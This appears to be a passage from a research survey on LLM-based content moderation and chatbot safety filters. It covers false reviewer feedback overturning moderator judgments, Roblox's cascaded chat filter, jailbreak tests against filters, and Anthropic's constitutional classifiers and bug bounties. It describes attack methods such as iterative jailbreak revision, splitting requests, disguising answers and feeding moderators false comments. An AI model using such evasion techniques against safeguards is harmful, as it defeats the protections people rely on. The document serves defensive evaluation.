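Here p is the share of comments that are false, a is the model's starting accuracy, c is the share of wrong judgments that correct comments fix, and k is the share of correct judgments that false comments overturn. For Qwen3-8B with the detailed comments (a = 0.76, c = 0.89, k = 0.71), feedback improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 28% of the comments are false. For Gemma, the limit is about 34%.

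These limits assume that false comments are spread evenly over all posts. An attacker would instead target the posts they care about, where the chance of overturning a correct judgment is k, no matter how honest the other reviewers are. A platform's average accuracy could therefore improve while a few people reliably got their own posts cleared or their opponents' posts removed.

Training models to resist pressure can also make them reject good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the model abandoned them 33 percentage points less often, but the share of its errors that it corrected when shown real evidence fell by 49 to 54 points. Training for both goals at once helped, but on some datasets the model still did worse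 on one of them.

Their models could compare an objection with a passage of evidence. A reviewer's comment on a post is often only an interpretation, which may make it even harder for a model to learn which objections to accept.

Lu and colleagues allowed the moderator only a one-word label, so letting it reason before it answers might help it use correct feedback. In Lee's tests on multiple-choice questions, longer replies raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B fixed after a challenge from 12% to 43%. But they also raised the share of correct answers it abandoned from 8% to 14%, so longer replies alone may not protect correct judgments.

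Another option is to start a new session and present both opinions side by side. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared this with sending the objection as a follow-up. The eight models tested accepted a detailed counterargument 56% of the time in a follow-up and 44% of the time side by side. The side-by-side format reduced acceptance of wrong counterarguments from 45% to 31%, but also of correct ones from 66% to 56%. This format therefore made the models more reluctant to change their answers in general, and only slightly better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Both opinions would also need similar detail and authority. In Lu and colleagues' test, the model's first answer was a single word, while the supposed annotator could offer a definition and a reason.

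### Reviewers, appeals and reports

The attacker in this study could write comments that the model treated as coming from a trained annotator. On a real platform, the attacker could be a dishonest reviewer or someone who had taken over a reviewer's account. An honest reviewer who misunderstood the policy could do the same damage. The platform can verify who is logged in, but this doesn't show that their comment is true.

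*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies a feedback loop on X in which LLMs revise notes on posts after people suggest changes. The notes add context to posts without removing them. Other people rate the notes before publication, so one misleading suggestion isn't enough to publish a bad note.

Appeals let ordinary users argue with a decision, and a user whose hateful post was removed has an obvious reason to call it a joke or a quotation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* promises human review of appeals against disabled accounts, but not of appeals over individual posts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, wrongly banned users can often appeal only to more AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise.

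An LLM may prepare the case even when a person makes the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that summarize evidence and write policy-based justifications for human reviewers. A misleading appeal could then influence the reviewer through the model's summary.

Coordinated reports could lead the model to flag a harmless post if many users accused it of the same violation and the pipeline passed their claims to the model. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that larger unanimous groups influenced models more, but that models gave much less weight to opinions attributed to friends than to those attributed to human experts. Presenting reports as unverified user claims rather than a reviewer's findings might therefore reduce their influence. Lu and colleagues tested neither appeals nor reports, so how well either would work is still unknown.

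A wrongful removal can do harm even if the platform soon reverses it. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in October 2026, at the height of a national day of action. Meta blamed its automated protections, and nothing in the article suggests that false complaints were the cause. But people using false complaints to silence such an account would need the suspension to last only an hour or two.

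Removing the appeals process would also remove a check on the moderator. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals are valuable because users decide which removals to contest, independently of the platform's own quality measurements. The number of successful appeals can therefore serve as a minimum estimate of wrongful removals, even though many affected users never appeal. That minimum is reliable only if users can't persuade the appeals reviewer to reverse correct decisions. If an LLM decides appeals, people would have to check a sample of its reversals before the platform counted them as moderation errors.

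## Roblox's three-part filter and the case for combining rules with models

In March 2026, Roblox began sending some chat messages to very large language models, in addition to the fixed rules and small classifiers it already used. A word list misses any wording that nobody has added to it, but unlike a language model, it can't be manipulated by an instruction in a post or a false comment from a reviewer. Whether combining rules with language models leads to fewer mistakes than using either alone depends largely on whether they miss different messages.

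The first part of the filter is a set of rules that, according to Roblox, can block new kinds of forbidden content within minutes of a real-world event. The second is a group of small specialized models. Roblox uses a larger model to help train them on a regularly updated set of real and simulated messages. They are good at narrow tasks such as finding forbidden words, but they reason poorly, so they struggle with terms whose use is still changing.

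The third part consists of very large models, which can take more context into account but receive only the messages that the small models are unsure about. Roblox says it doesn't use them on every message because they are too slow for live chat and their mistakes often increase false positives. In The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026), Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, adds that this part assesses a user's intent over time. That could help with messages that players split over several lines, though neither account gives the number of earlier lines the models receive.

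Roblox has published one of its small models, PII Classifier, which detects attempts to share or request personal information. Roblox (2025) reports that it handles more than 200,000 requests a second at peak and answers 90% of them in under a tenth of a second. To keep the model up to date, Roblox finds players who have had messages blocked and collects their other messages that got through, because these are more likely to contain a successful evasion. People label these messages, and Roblox trains the model on them. The second version also reads recent lines from everyone in the conversation, and drops the oldest ones if the text gets too long.

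### A twentyfold reduction from an unknown starting point

Roblox says the three-part filter is better at detecting leetspeak and more sophisticated evasion. It also says the filter reduced "the prevalence of false negatives" twentyfold for messages that share or ask for personal information, such as phone numbers and social media names. In its press release, Roblox bases these claims on early results from its own testing.

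The announcement doesn't give the old filter's miss rate. If the old filter missed 40 of every 100 attempts to share a phone number, the new one misses two, but if the old one missed only two in 100, the new one misses one in 1,000. The announcement also doesn't describe the test messages or give the number of harmless messages the filter now blocks.

In November 2025, Roblox reported that its PII Classifier caught 98% of English conversations with potential personal information. A twentyfold reduction in misses from there would mean catching 99.9%. But months after the new filter launched, the company's regional manager still gave the figure as 98% in PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says “chat will remain off in the majority of the Middle East”* (2026). The older figure may describe one model on a fixed test set, while the twentyfold reduction describes the whole filter. The old filter may also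 have been much worse in practice than 98% suggests.

The 2025 announcement gave a false positive rate of 1% on Roblox's internal test set. At that rate, the model would wrongly flag about 61 million of the 6.1 billion messages that players send each day. The actual number could be very different, because the test set may not resemble ordinary chat and Roblox may use a different threshold in practice.

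Results can also change a lot with the test set. The first version of PII Classifier had an F1 score of 94% on the test set Roblox used in 2025. On a newer internal set, the same model scores 63% and its successor 91%, according to Roblox's description of the second version. The newer set may contain harder evasions, but the first version also received only the lines of the player it was judging in this comparison, while the second received the whole conversation.

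Outsiders have little chance of checking the full filter. In its reply to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Roblox redacted details of its moderation to keep bad actors from using them. Redacting word lists and thresholds is reasonable, but an evader would learn very little from a miss rate published alongside a false positive rate. Roblox has released through ROOST, an organization that shares open-source safety tools, a set of artificial chats built around evasion techniques. Anyone can use the chats to test the small classifier, but not the three parts together.

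### Known spellings and cases that need context

Kaushik and colleagues (2026), whose audit recorded Roblox's chat before this change, recommend a similar division of labor in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. They suggest using fixed patterns, approximate string matching, and regularly updated lists of slang and code words, which they argue might catch altered spellings better than language models do, in less time and with less computing power. Roblox could then use language models mainly for serious cases such as grooming, where each line may be free of forbidden words.

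Approximate string matching counts how many single-character changes separate two words. "H4cker" is one change away from "hacker", but so are "backer", "packer" and "hacked". If the games forum that bans accusations of cheating allowed one change, its filter would catch "player two is a h4cker" but also flag a post thanking a backer of the game. Similarly, a pattern that matches any word containing "hack" would catch "hacks" and "hacking", but also the place name "Hackney".

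Normalization would handle this example better, because it restores "hacker" exactly and leaves "backer" alone, but it only works for substitutions in its table. A filter could combine both methods by treating a swap between lookalike characters as a smaller change than a swap between unrelated letters.

Normalization can also garble ordinary numbers, so the rules should work on a normalized copy of the text while the models receive the original. That way, a bad conversion doesn't affect every filter.

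The auditors didn't test their proposal, and Roblox's experience partly contradicts it. Roblox says its small models were already good at finding listed words, and that combining them with very large models improved the detection of leetspeak. Fillies and colleagues also found that most general-purpose models still recognized misinformation after heavy letter substitution. More string matching might therefore mostly catch messages that the models would have caught anyway.

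Speed seems to be a stronger argument for rules, because staff can block a new spelling as soon as they notice it, without retraining a classifier.

### What a second filter adds

A hypothetical example with invented rates shows how much a combination could help. Out of a million messages, 1% violate the rules, which makes 10,000 violations and 990,000 permitted messages. A set of rules catches 40% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted messages. A model catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other will make it too, the results are:

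| What the platform blocks | Violations missed | Permitted messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the rules flag | 6,000 | 990 |
| Messages the model flags | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| Messages either one flags | 1,200 | About 10,880 |
| Messages both flag | 6,800 | About 10 |

If a flag from either filter is enough to block a message, violations get through only when both filters miss them. The rules miss 60% of violations and the model misses 20% of those, so 12%, or 1,200, get through. A permitted message has a 0.999 × 0.99, or 98.901%, chance of passing both filters, so the other 1.099%, or about 10,880 messages, are wrongly flagged. Compared with using the model alone, adding the rules catches 800 more violations and wrongly flags about 980 more permitted messages.

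This gain disappears if the model also catches every violation that the rules catch. The combination then misses 2,000 violations, as many as the model alone, and still produces the extra false positives if those remain independent. At the other extreme, the rules might catch all 2,000 violations that the model misses, and the combination would miss none.

The share of violations that a word list catches is therefore a poor measure of what it adds to a model. A list that catches only 500 violations, all of which the model misses, is more useful than one that catches 4,000 the model would have caught anyway. A platform can measure the list's contribution by running both filters on the same labeled messages and counting the violations that neither flags.

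Requiring both the rules and the model to flag a message nearly eliminates false positives in the table, but real filters may do much worse because both can make the same mistake. For example, "I saw a film about a hacker" could trigger a word list and also a classifier that has learned to react to the word "hacker". If the model also flags half of the permitted messages that the rules flag, false positives rise from 10 to 495. Requiring both flags also makes the filter easier to evade, because a post that manipulates an LLM moderator into approving it gets through even if the rules flagged it.

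The best way to combine the filters depends on what happens to a flagged message. Masking one harmless line is usually a minor annoyance, so a platform might mask a message whenever either filter flags it. It could require both filters and a human reviewer to agree before suspending an account.

### Why filters miss the same messages

Some violations are easier to detect than others, and this alone can make the errors overlap. Suppose that half of the 10,000 violations use plain wording and the other half are disguised. The rules and the model still catch 40% and 80% overall, but both do better on plain wording:

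| | 5,000 plain violations | 5,000 disguised violations | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules catch | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Model catches | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Both miss | 20 | 1,900 | 1,920 |

Even if errors are independent within each column, the combination misses 1,920 violations instead of 1,200, because most of what the rules catch is so obvious that the model would catch it too.

This strengthens the case for the auditors' proposal. Suppose staff aim the rules at known disguises, and the rules then catch 30% of disguised violations and only 50% of plain ones. The rules still catch 40% overall, but the rules and model together now miss 1,380 violations. Rules for common swear words would add less, though the platform could still use them to save computing time.

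People who try to evade the filters increase the overlap. A player whose message is blocked can change it until it passes both filters, then reuse that version and share it with friends. The 12% miss rate in the first calculation applies to violations chosen at random, so it doesn't account for this reuse. Over time, a growing share of violations will use wording that neither filter recognizes.

Adding a second language model may not help much against this. In tests by Jian and colleagues, about half of a set of rewritten messages that got past one leading model also got past another. Models trained on similar text can have similar gaps in their knowledge, and Roblox's small models may also have learned some mistakes from the larger model used to train them. Roblox doesn't say whether the very large models that now review uncertain messages are related to that larger model.

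Filters are less likely to miss the same abuse if they use different information. A model that reads the last ten lines of chat can catch an accusation split across several messages, which both a word list and a single-message classifier would miss. A complaint from another player can reveal an insult that looks harmless in any transcript.

### Cascades and confident mistakes

When a platform applies rules first, its choice of which messages to send on to the model affects both the model's workload and the errors. Sending every message that passes the rules gives the same result as blocking when either filter flags a message. This saves very little work, because the rules in the example remove only 4,990 messages out of a million. If the platform instead sends only the messages that the rules flag, it saves almost all of the work, but a message is then blocked only when both filters flag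 it, and the model never sees the 6,000 violations that the rules missed.

Roblox's cascade works differently, because the small models decide the clear cases and pass on the uncertain ones. To continue the hypothetical example, suppose the rules have already blocked 4,000 violations and 990 permitted messages. A small model then handles the rest as follows:

| Small model's decision | Remaining violations | Remaining permitted messages |
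|---|---|---|
| Block | 3,600 (60%) | About 1,980 (0.2%) |
| Send to the large model | 1,800 (30%) | About 29,670 (3%) |
| Pass | 600 (10%) | About 957,360 (96.8%) |

If the large model catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted messages, the whole pipeline misses 780 violations and wrongly flags about 3,560 messages. The large model processes only about 3% of all messages. These totals can't be fairly compared with those in the earlier table, because this pipeline adds a more accurate model.

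The small model confidently passed 600 of the 780 missed violations, so even a perfect large model would not catch those 600. A more accurate small model, or one whose confidence scores better indicate when it is likely to be wrong, could reduce that number. These improvements matter most for new disguises, because a model may confidently pass an unfamiliar code word.

The large model's 90% is also hard to achieve because it receives the messages that were difficult for another model. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmark messages may be a poor guide to how well it does on these.

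A platform can look for confident mistakes by sending a random sample of the passed messages to the large model, but it needs a big sample. In this example, 10,000 passed messages would contain only about six violations. If the large model wrongly flagged 2% of the others, people would have to find those few violations among about 200 false alarms.

It would be more efficient to review messages that are suspicious for some reason other than the small model's score. Roblox already uses earlier blocks to find training examples, and it could also use them to choose which messages the large models read. In the auditors' recordings, about 4.3% of chat lines contained masked text. Sending the next two lines from the same player to a large model would add at most about 9% of all messages to its workload, and probably less, because masked messages tend to come from the same few players. This would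 still be a large increase if the large models now read only a few percent of the chat, but the extra review would target players who may be looking for a way around the filter.

Reports from other players could serve the same purpose. The auditors suspect many people don't bother to report abuse because they see the filter catch someone's messages and that person keep posting. They recommend showing users that reports lead to results. Kaufman says Roblox also uses reports to train the second part of its filter, so a lack of reports could weaken the small models too.

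### Cost and waiting time

Roblox doesn't say how many messages its very large models review. If they reviewed 3% of 6.1 billion daily messages, they would process about 183 million a day, or 2,100 a second on average. Evaders could raise the platform's costs by flooding the chat with messages too ambiguous for the small models to classify reliably.

The company also doesn't explain what other players see while a large model is checking a message. Holding the message back would slow the conversation, and showing it immediately could expose players to harm before the filter removes it. Masking it until the check finishes would be safer but could make many harmless messages useless in a fast game.

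The same question arises when a model fails to respond. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MAP-V, a system that hides posts from a user's feed according to rules the user can edit. If its online image analysis fails, a smaller local model compares the image with those rules and blocks it if the match is close enough. This keeps the protection running during an outage but can lead to more false positives.

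MAP-V combines rules and models in another way. Its rules are written descriptions of unwanted content, and a language model may apply one only if it can point to an explicit fact in the post. On 473 deliberately confusing posts, MAP-V's false positive rate was 74.3% lower than a text-only filter's. Requiring explicit facts may have helped, but MAP-V could also read images, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

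### A word list written by a language model

A language model can help write a filter's rules. For *FLAME* (2025), Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues used one to build a list of around 100,000 banned phrases. They chose forbidden topics and had an unmoderated model write messages about them. A program then reduced each word to its basic form, such as "hurts" to "hurt", and collected common phrases of up to three words. They then removed any phrase that appeared in a collection of 20,000 harmless messages.

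FLAME blocks any chatbot answer that contains one of these phrases. Each check takes 2 to 5 milliseconds and uses a tenth of a processor core. In a test with 9,178 messages, FLAME caught 90.9% of those on banned topics and wrongly flagged 1.38% of the others.

Its precision was 98.7%, but only because more than half of the test messages were about banned topics. If only 1% of messages had been about banned topics, as in the hypothetical example, the same error rates would give a precision of about 40%.

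False positives also add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a user has a 4.9% chance of at least one wrong flag in five messages. If the filter also checks the chatbot's five answers, the chance is almost 10%. When Bakulin and colleagues deployed FLAME, the share of conversations with a wrong flag was only about 1.8 times the rate per message, probably because most conversations stayed far from the banned topics. A player who often uses a harmless word that the filter wrongly flags would run into false positives much more often than this average suggests.

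Bakulin and colleagues also combined FLAME with the built-in filter of GigaChat, the Russian chatbot whose model wrote the messages for the phrase list. The combination resisted attacks only slightly better than FLAME alone, as one would expect if the two filters mostly catch the same answers. The researchers judged the gain too small to justify the additional false positives.

The phrase list worked best on the chatbot it came from. With FLAME in place, attackers who tried many variations of forbidden requests succeeded with 3.8% of them on GigaChat but 47% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Bakulin and colleagues therefore recommend building a new list for each model.

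Chat between people would be even harder, because players differ in vocabulary at least as much as chatbots do and deliberately change their wording when a filter blocks them. Chatbots usually write with standard spelling, so FLAME only has to remove grammatical endings. That would turn "hackers" into "hacker" but leave "h4cker" unchanged.

### Other languages

Roblox turned off chat in Arabic-speaking countries in the Middle East in September 2025, after discussions with regulators. In November 2026, Al Shouk reported that chat remained off entirely in the United Arab Emirates. Roblox says chat will stay off in most of the region until Arabic moderation is closer to the level of its English models.

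Adding more parts to a filter doesn't solve this problem if all of them are weak in the same language. Suppose that rules catch only 10% of violations in a language and a model catches 50%. Even if their errors are independent, the two together miss 45%, compared with 12% in the earlier example.

Rules that work in English can also damage Arabic text. Many Arabic speakers type in Latin letters and use digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, as in "mar7aba" ("hello"). A normalization table for English leetspeak might turn the 7 into a t and produce "martaba", a different word. The filter would need to identify the language first, which is difficult in short messages that mix Arabic and English.

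The second version of PII Classifier covers 189 languages, up from 17, partly because Roblox generated more artificial training examples. Roblox hasn't published results for each language, and artificial examples may not sound like real children. Kaufman says the company is particularly interested in Arabic models that understand colloquial speech, "the way children actually speak day-to-day", as well as formal Arabic.

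In a cascade, if the small model is often unsure about Arabic, the large model has to read many more messages, which increases cost and delay.

Turning chat off blocks all harmful messages, but it also blocks all permitted ones, including those in English. It also leaves Roblox with fewer recent Arabic messages to learn from, and Roblox relies on studying how players respond to the filter to keep PII Classifier up to date.

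## Chatbot safety filters tested as whole systems

The kinds of models that moderate posts also guard chatbots. A developer can add an input filter to check each request before it reaches the chatbot and an output filter to check each answer. Someone who wants a forbidden answer may try a jailbreak, a way of writing the request that gets the chatbot to comply. With both filters, a jailbreak succeeds only if the request passes the input filter, the chatbot gives a harmful answer, and that answer passes the output filter.

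Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this system as a formula:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

An input filter either passes the user's request to the chatbot or blocks it, and an output filter either passes the chatbot's answer to the user or blocks it. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the input filter half the time, the chatbot gives a harmful answer in 80% of those cases, and half of those answers pass the output filter. The jailbreak then succeeds in 20% of attempts, although testing the chatbot alone might show a success rate of 80%.

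The three steps affect one another. A disguise heavy enough to fool the input filter may also confuse the chatbot into giving a useless answer. Someone posting a hateful message doesn't have this problem, because the message is already written and only has to get past the moderator.

### Known jailbreaks against six filters

Xin and colleagues took 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven chatbots, from small open models to GPT-4o. Some methods use a second language model to revise the request until it works. Others disguise the request, embed it in a harmless-looking task or build up to it over several turns.

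Three of the six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Two others, PromptGuard and InjecGuard, are small models that look for jailbreaks and injected instructions. The sixth, GradSafe, examines how a request would affect a model's parameters during training, and it checks only requests, not answers.

The table shows results for two of the methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Without filters, repeated revision produced harmful answers to 88% of the requests, and embedding the requests in another task produced them for 85%, as judged by GPT-4.

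| Filter | Repeated revision: undetected | Embedded request: undetected | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 34% | 35% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard | 10% | 5% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 1% | 100% | 0.2 |
| InjecGuard | 58% | 8% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 14% | 99% | 12% | 41 |
| o3 | 1% | 0% | 14% | 7 |

These percentages are upper limits on success against the whole system, because they include undetected attempts that produced no harmful answer. For repeated revision, only 12% of attempts failed without filters, so the true success rate is at most 12 percentage points lower. With OpenAI's service in place, between 22% and 34% of attempts would have succeeded, down from 88% without filters.

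The undetected share is much less informative for weaker jailbreaks. One method got harmful answers from Vicuna-7B only 12% of the time, yet 81% of its attempts passed OpenAI's service undetected, probably because most of them produced no harmful answer for the output filter to catch. A model that resists jailbreaks refuses more often, and an output filter is right to let refusals through. This could explain why more attempts went undetected on the more resistant Llama models. Xin and colleagues suggest instead that jailbreaks that work on those models are also harder to detect.

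The paper's main conclusion is that nearly every attack method tested can be detected by at least one of the six filters. This is less impressive than it sounds because one of them, PromptGuard, detected almost every attack but also flagged every harmless request. An operator who blocked whatever any of the filters flagged would therefore have blocked every harmless request too.

The results for o3 are better evidence that filters help. At most about 9% of attempts got past it for any combination of method and chatbot. It flagged 14% of the harmless requests, but these were unusually hard to tell from harmful ones. One asked how bomb technology had developed over recent decades, while its harmful counterpart asked how to make a bomb. Ordinary users would probably see fewer wrong refusals. But the harmless requests were all plainly worded, so the test didn't measure whether the filters would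 flag a harmless puzzle or role-play that looked like a jailbreak.

Individual figures need some caution because a few contradict one another. For example, PromptGuard supposedly detected 99% of one method's requests to GPT-4o, but 29% of the same attempts went undetected.

A more important limitation is that most of the methods were designed to beat a chatbot without filters. When a second model revised a request, it based the revision on the chatbot's reply, not on a filter's verdict. The study shows that many published success rates are too high for chatbots with good filters, but not how those filters would do against someone trying to get past them.

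### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, describes filters designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones.

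The company turns the list into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones.
4. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with ordinary harmless texts from contractors.

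The games forum could use the same method. It might list accusing another player of cheating as forbidden and discussing films about hackers as permitted. A model could then generate thousands of examples of each. If "h4cker" appeared in both groups, the classifier would be less likely to treat the spelling itself as a violation. When the forum changed a rule, it could edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

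The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It can therefore stop an answer partway through, and the user can start reading before the answer is finished.

### Paid testers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants had ten questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

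About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 for partial successes and surveys. One report seemed to be a complete success, but only because a programming error let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

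The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation, covered only chemical weapons and was much less likely to refuse harmless requests. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, refusals rose to about 1.74%.

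In the automated test, no single way of altering the requests worked on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the improved classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks, but a participant in a public challenge soon got one past them.

Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. It held for the first five days. On the last two days, four participants, who shared $55,000, got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak.

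The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader quickly told participants whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update them when someone found a weakness.

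### Judging the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two general weaknesses in the original design. People could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or have the chatbot disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier did not see. Roblox players exploited a similar gap by splitting messages over several lines.

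These disguises also made the chatbot less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in plain language, but 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. The difference between the disguises is worrying because it suggests attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the request and answer together. This was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. In the next version, a smaller classifier screened all traffic first and sent only about 10% of it to the larger one, which reduced the compute needed.

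The final version screens conversations with a linear probe, which multiplies thousands of the chatbot's internal values by learned weights at each token and adds up the results to get a score. This adds almost no computation because the chatbot already has to compute those values. The system smooths the score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to an exchange classifier. For those, the system combined the two scores:

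Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe and classifier together did better than two exchange classifiers, probably because their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two exchange classifiers. But on a platform that moderates messages between people, the probe takes this little extra compute only if a large model already reads every message.

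Cunningham and colleagues compared the four versions by counting "high-risk" failures, meaning jailbreaks that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Version | Computing cost compared with the first | High-risk failures found | Failures per 1,000 queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
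| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last version is almost certainly cheaper to run than the 2025 system. Anthropic puts its cost at about 1% of the cost of running the chatbot, down from 23.7%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker for any single version. At the first version's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 failures on average, and if failures occurred independently, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer versions together had eight failures in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helped. The comparison still isn't exact, because Anthropic changed some questions, the rewards and the chatbots between rounds.

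The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the starting point. Anthropic reports an 87% drop to 0.05%, starting from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Compared with the first version in the table, the drop is about a third. The last version refused slightly more requests than the two before it.

### Old attacks and people who adapt

An operator can easily rerun a collection of old attacks after every change to check whether a known weakness has reopened. The same collection also allows a fair comparison between filters. If a published jailbreak works, the failure is serious because a user may need little skill to copy it. A filter that stops every attack in the collection may still fail against others.

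Paid testing can show that a new attack exists and roughly how much work it takes to find. In the last version, the only high-risk failure took a tester 30 hours to find. That is far too long for most people who are just curious, but not for someone seriously trying to build a weapon.

When testers find no universal jailbreak, that result holds only for those testers, the rewards they were offered and the hours they worked. No one in the bounty program for the two-stage cascade found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

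Rewards also affect what testers look for. In the 2025 program, the best reports often exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. Some participants asked a milder question than the one on the list. Others got very long answers, which were more likely to include the details the grader checked for. Testers could also claim the reward with only half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a more dangerous jailbreak.

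The failure rates from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly. The 4.4% in Anthropic's automated test is the share of prepared attempts that succeeded. The rate of 0.005 failures per 1,000 queries is the number of broad jailbreaks divided by the total number of messages testers sent, including early experiments and dead ends. It doesn't mean that a harmful request has a one in 200,000 chance of succeeding.

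Anthropic still pays for new attacks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals harmful biological information. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the attacks and the test questions, and it still applies after the company has fixed the problem. This keeps dangerous material private, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the results or trying the same attacks on another company's filters.

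Some outsiders do get access. Anthropic says that US and UK government institutes tested several versions of its classifiers before release. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though experts are taking increasingly long to find them for some models and types of harm.

### Why weapons and hate speech differ

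Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put special effort into biology, so the gap may not mean that other content is inherently harder to protect against. It does show that a chatbot can do well on weapons and still be weakly protected elsewhere.

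Some of the difference would probably remain even with equal effort. Someone trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so a filter can help even if it doesn't block them all. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An insult has only one step, so if it gets past the filter, its target can read it, even if the same trick would fail with other insults.

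Companies can also accept more false positives when the potential harm is severe. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, so users usually still got an answer. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced these interventions by about 85%.

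That figure shows how broad the original filter was more than how accurate the new one is. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't report how many it misses. The company also acknowledges that dangerous requests are hard to separate from legitimate research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it targets, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Fable 5 still blocks much professional research for this reason.

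A social platform couldn't start by blocking nearly every message about religion, race or sexuality and then spend two months apologizing to users. Twitch's filter held back supportive sentences, which is a similar problem on a smaller scale.

With hate speech, people also disagree about the rule itself. Specialists can usually check whether an answer contains the steps for making a known poison, and Anthropic's graders could compare answers with a list of expected details, but no such list exists for deciding whether a joke is hateful. Even members of the targeted communities often disagreed about reclaimed slurs. A model could turn a policy on slurs into thousands of consistent training examples, but the consistency would come from the policy's author and the model, not from agreement among the people affected.

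Paid testing would have the same problem, because someone has to decide which reports deserve a reward. A platform could pay only for messages that nearly everyone considers violations, but its results would leave out the disputed cases that cause many of the complaints. Anthropic's program pays only for attacks that get through, but a platform could also reward people for finding harmless messages that the filter blocks, like those the annotators wrote for *Learning from the Worst*.
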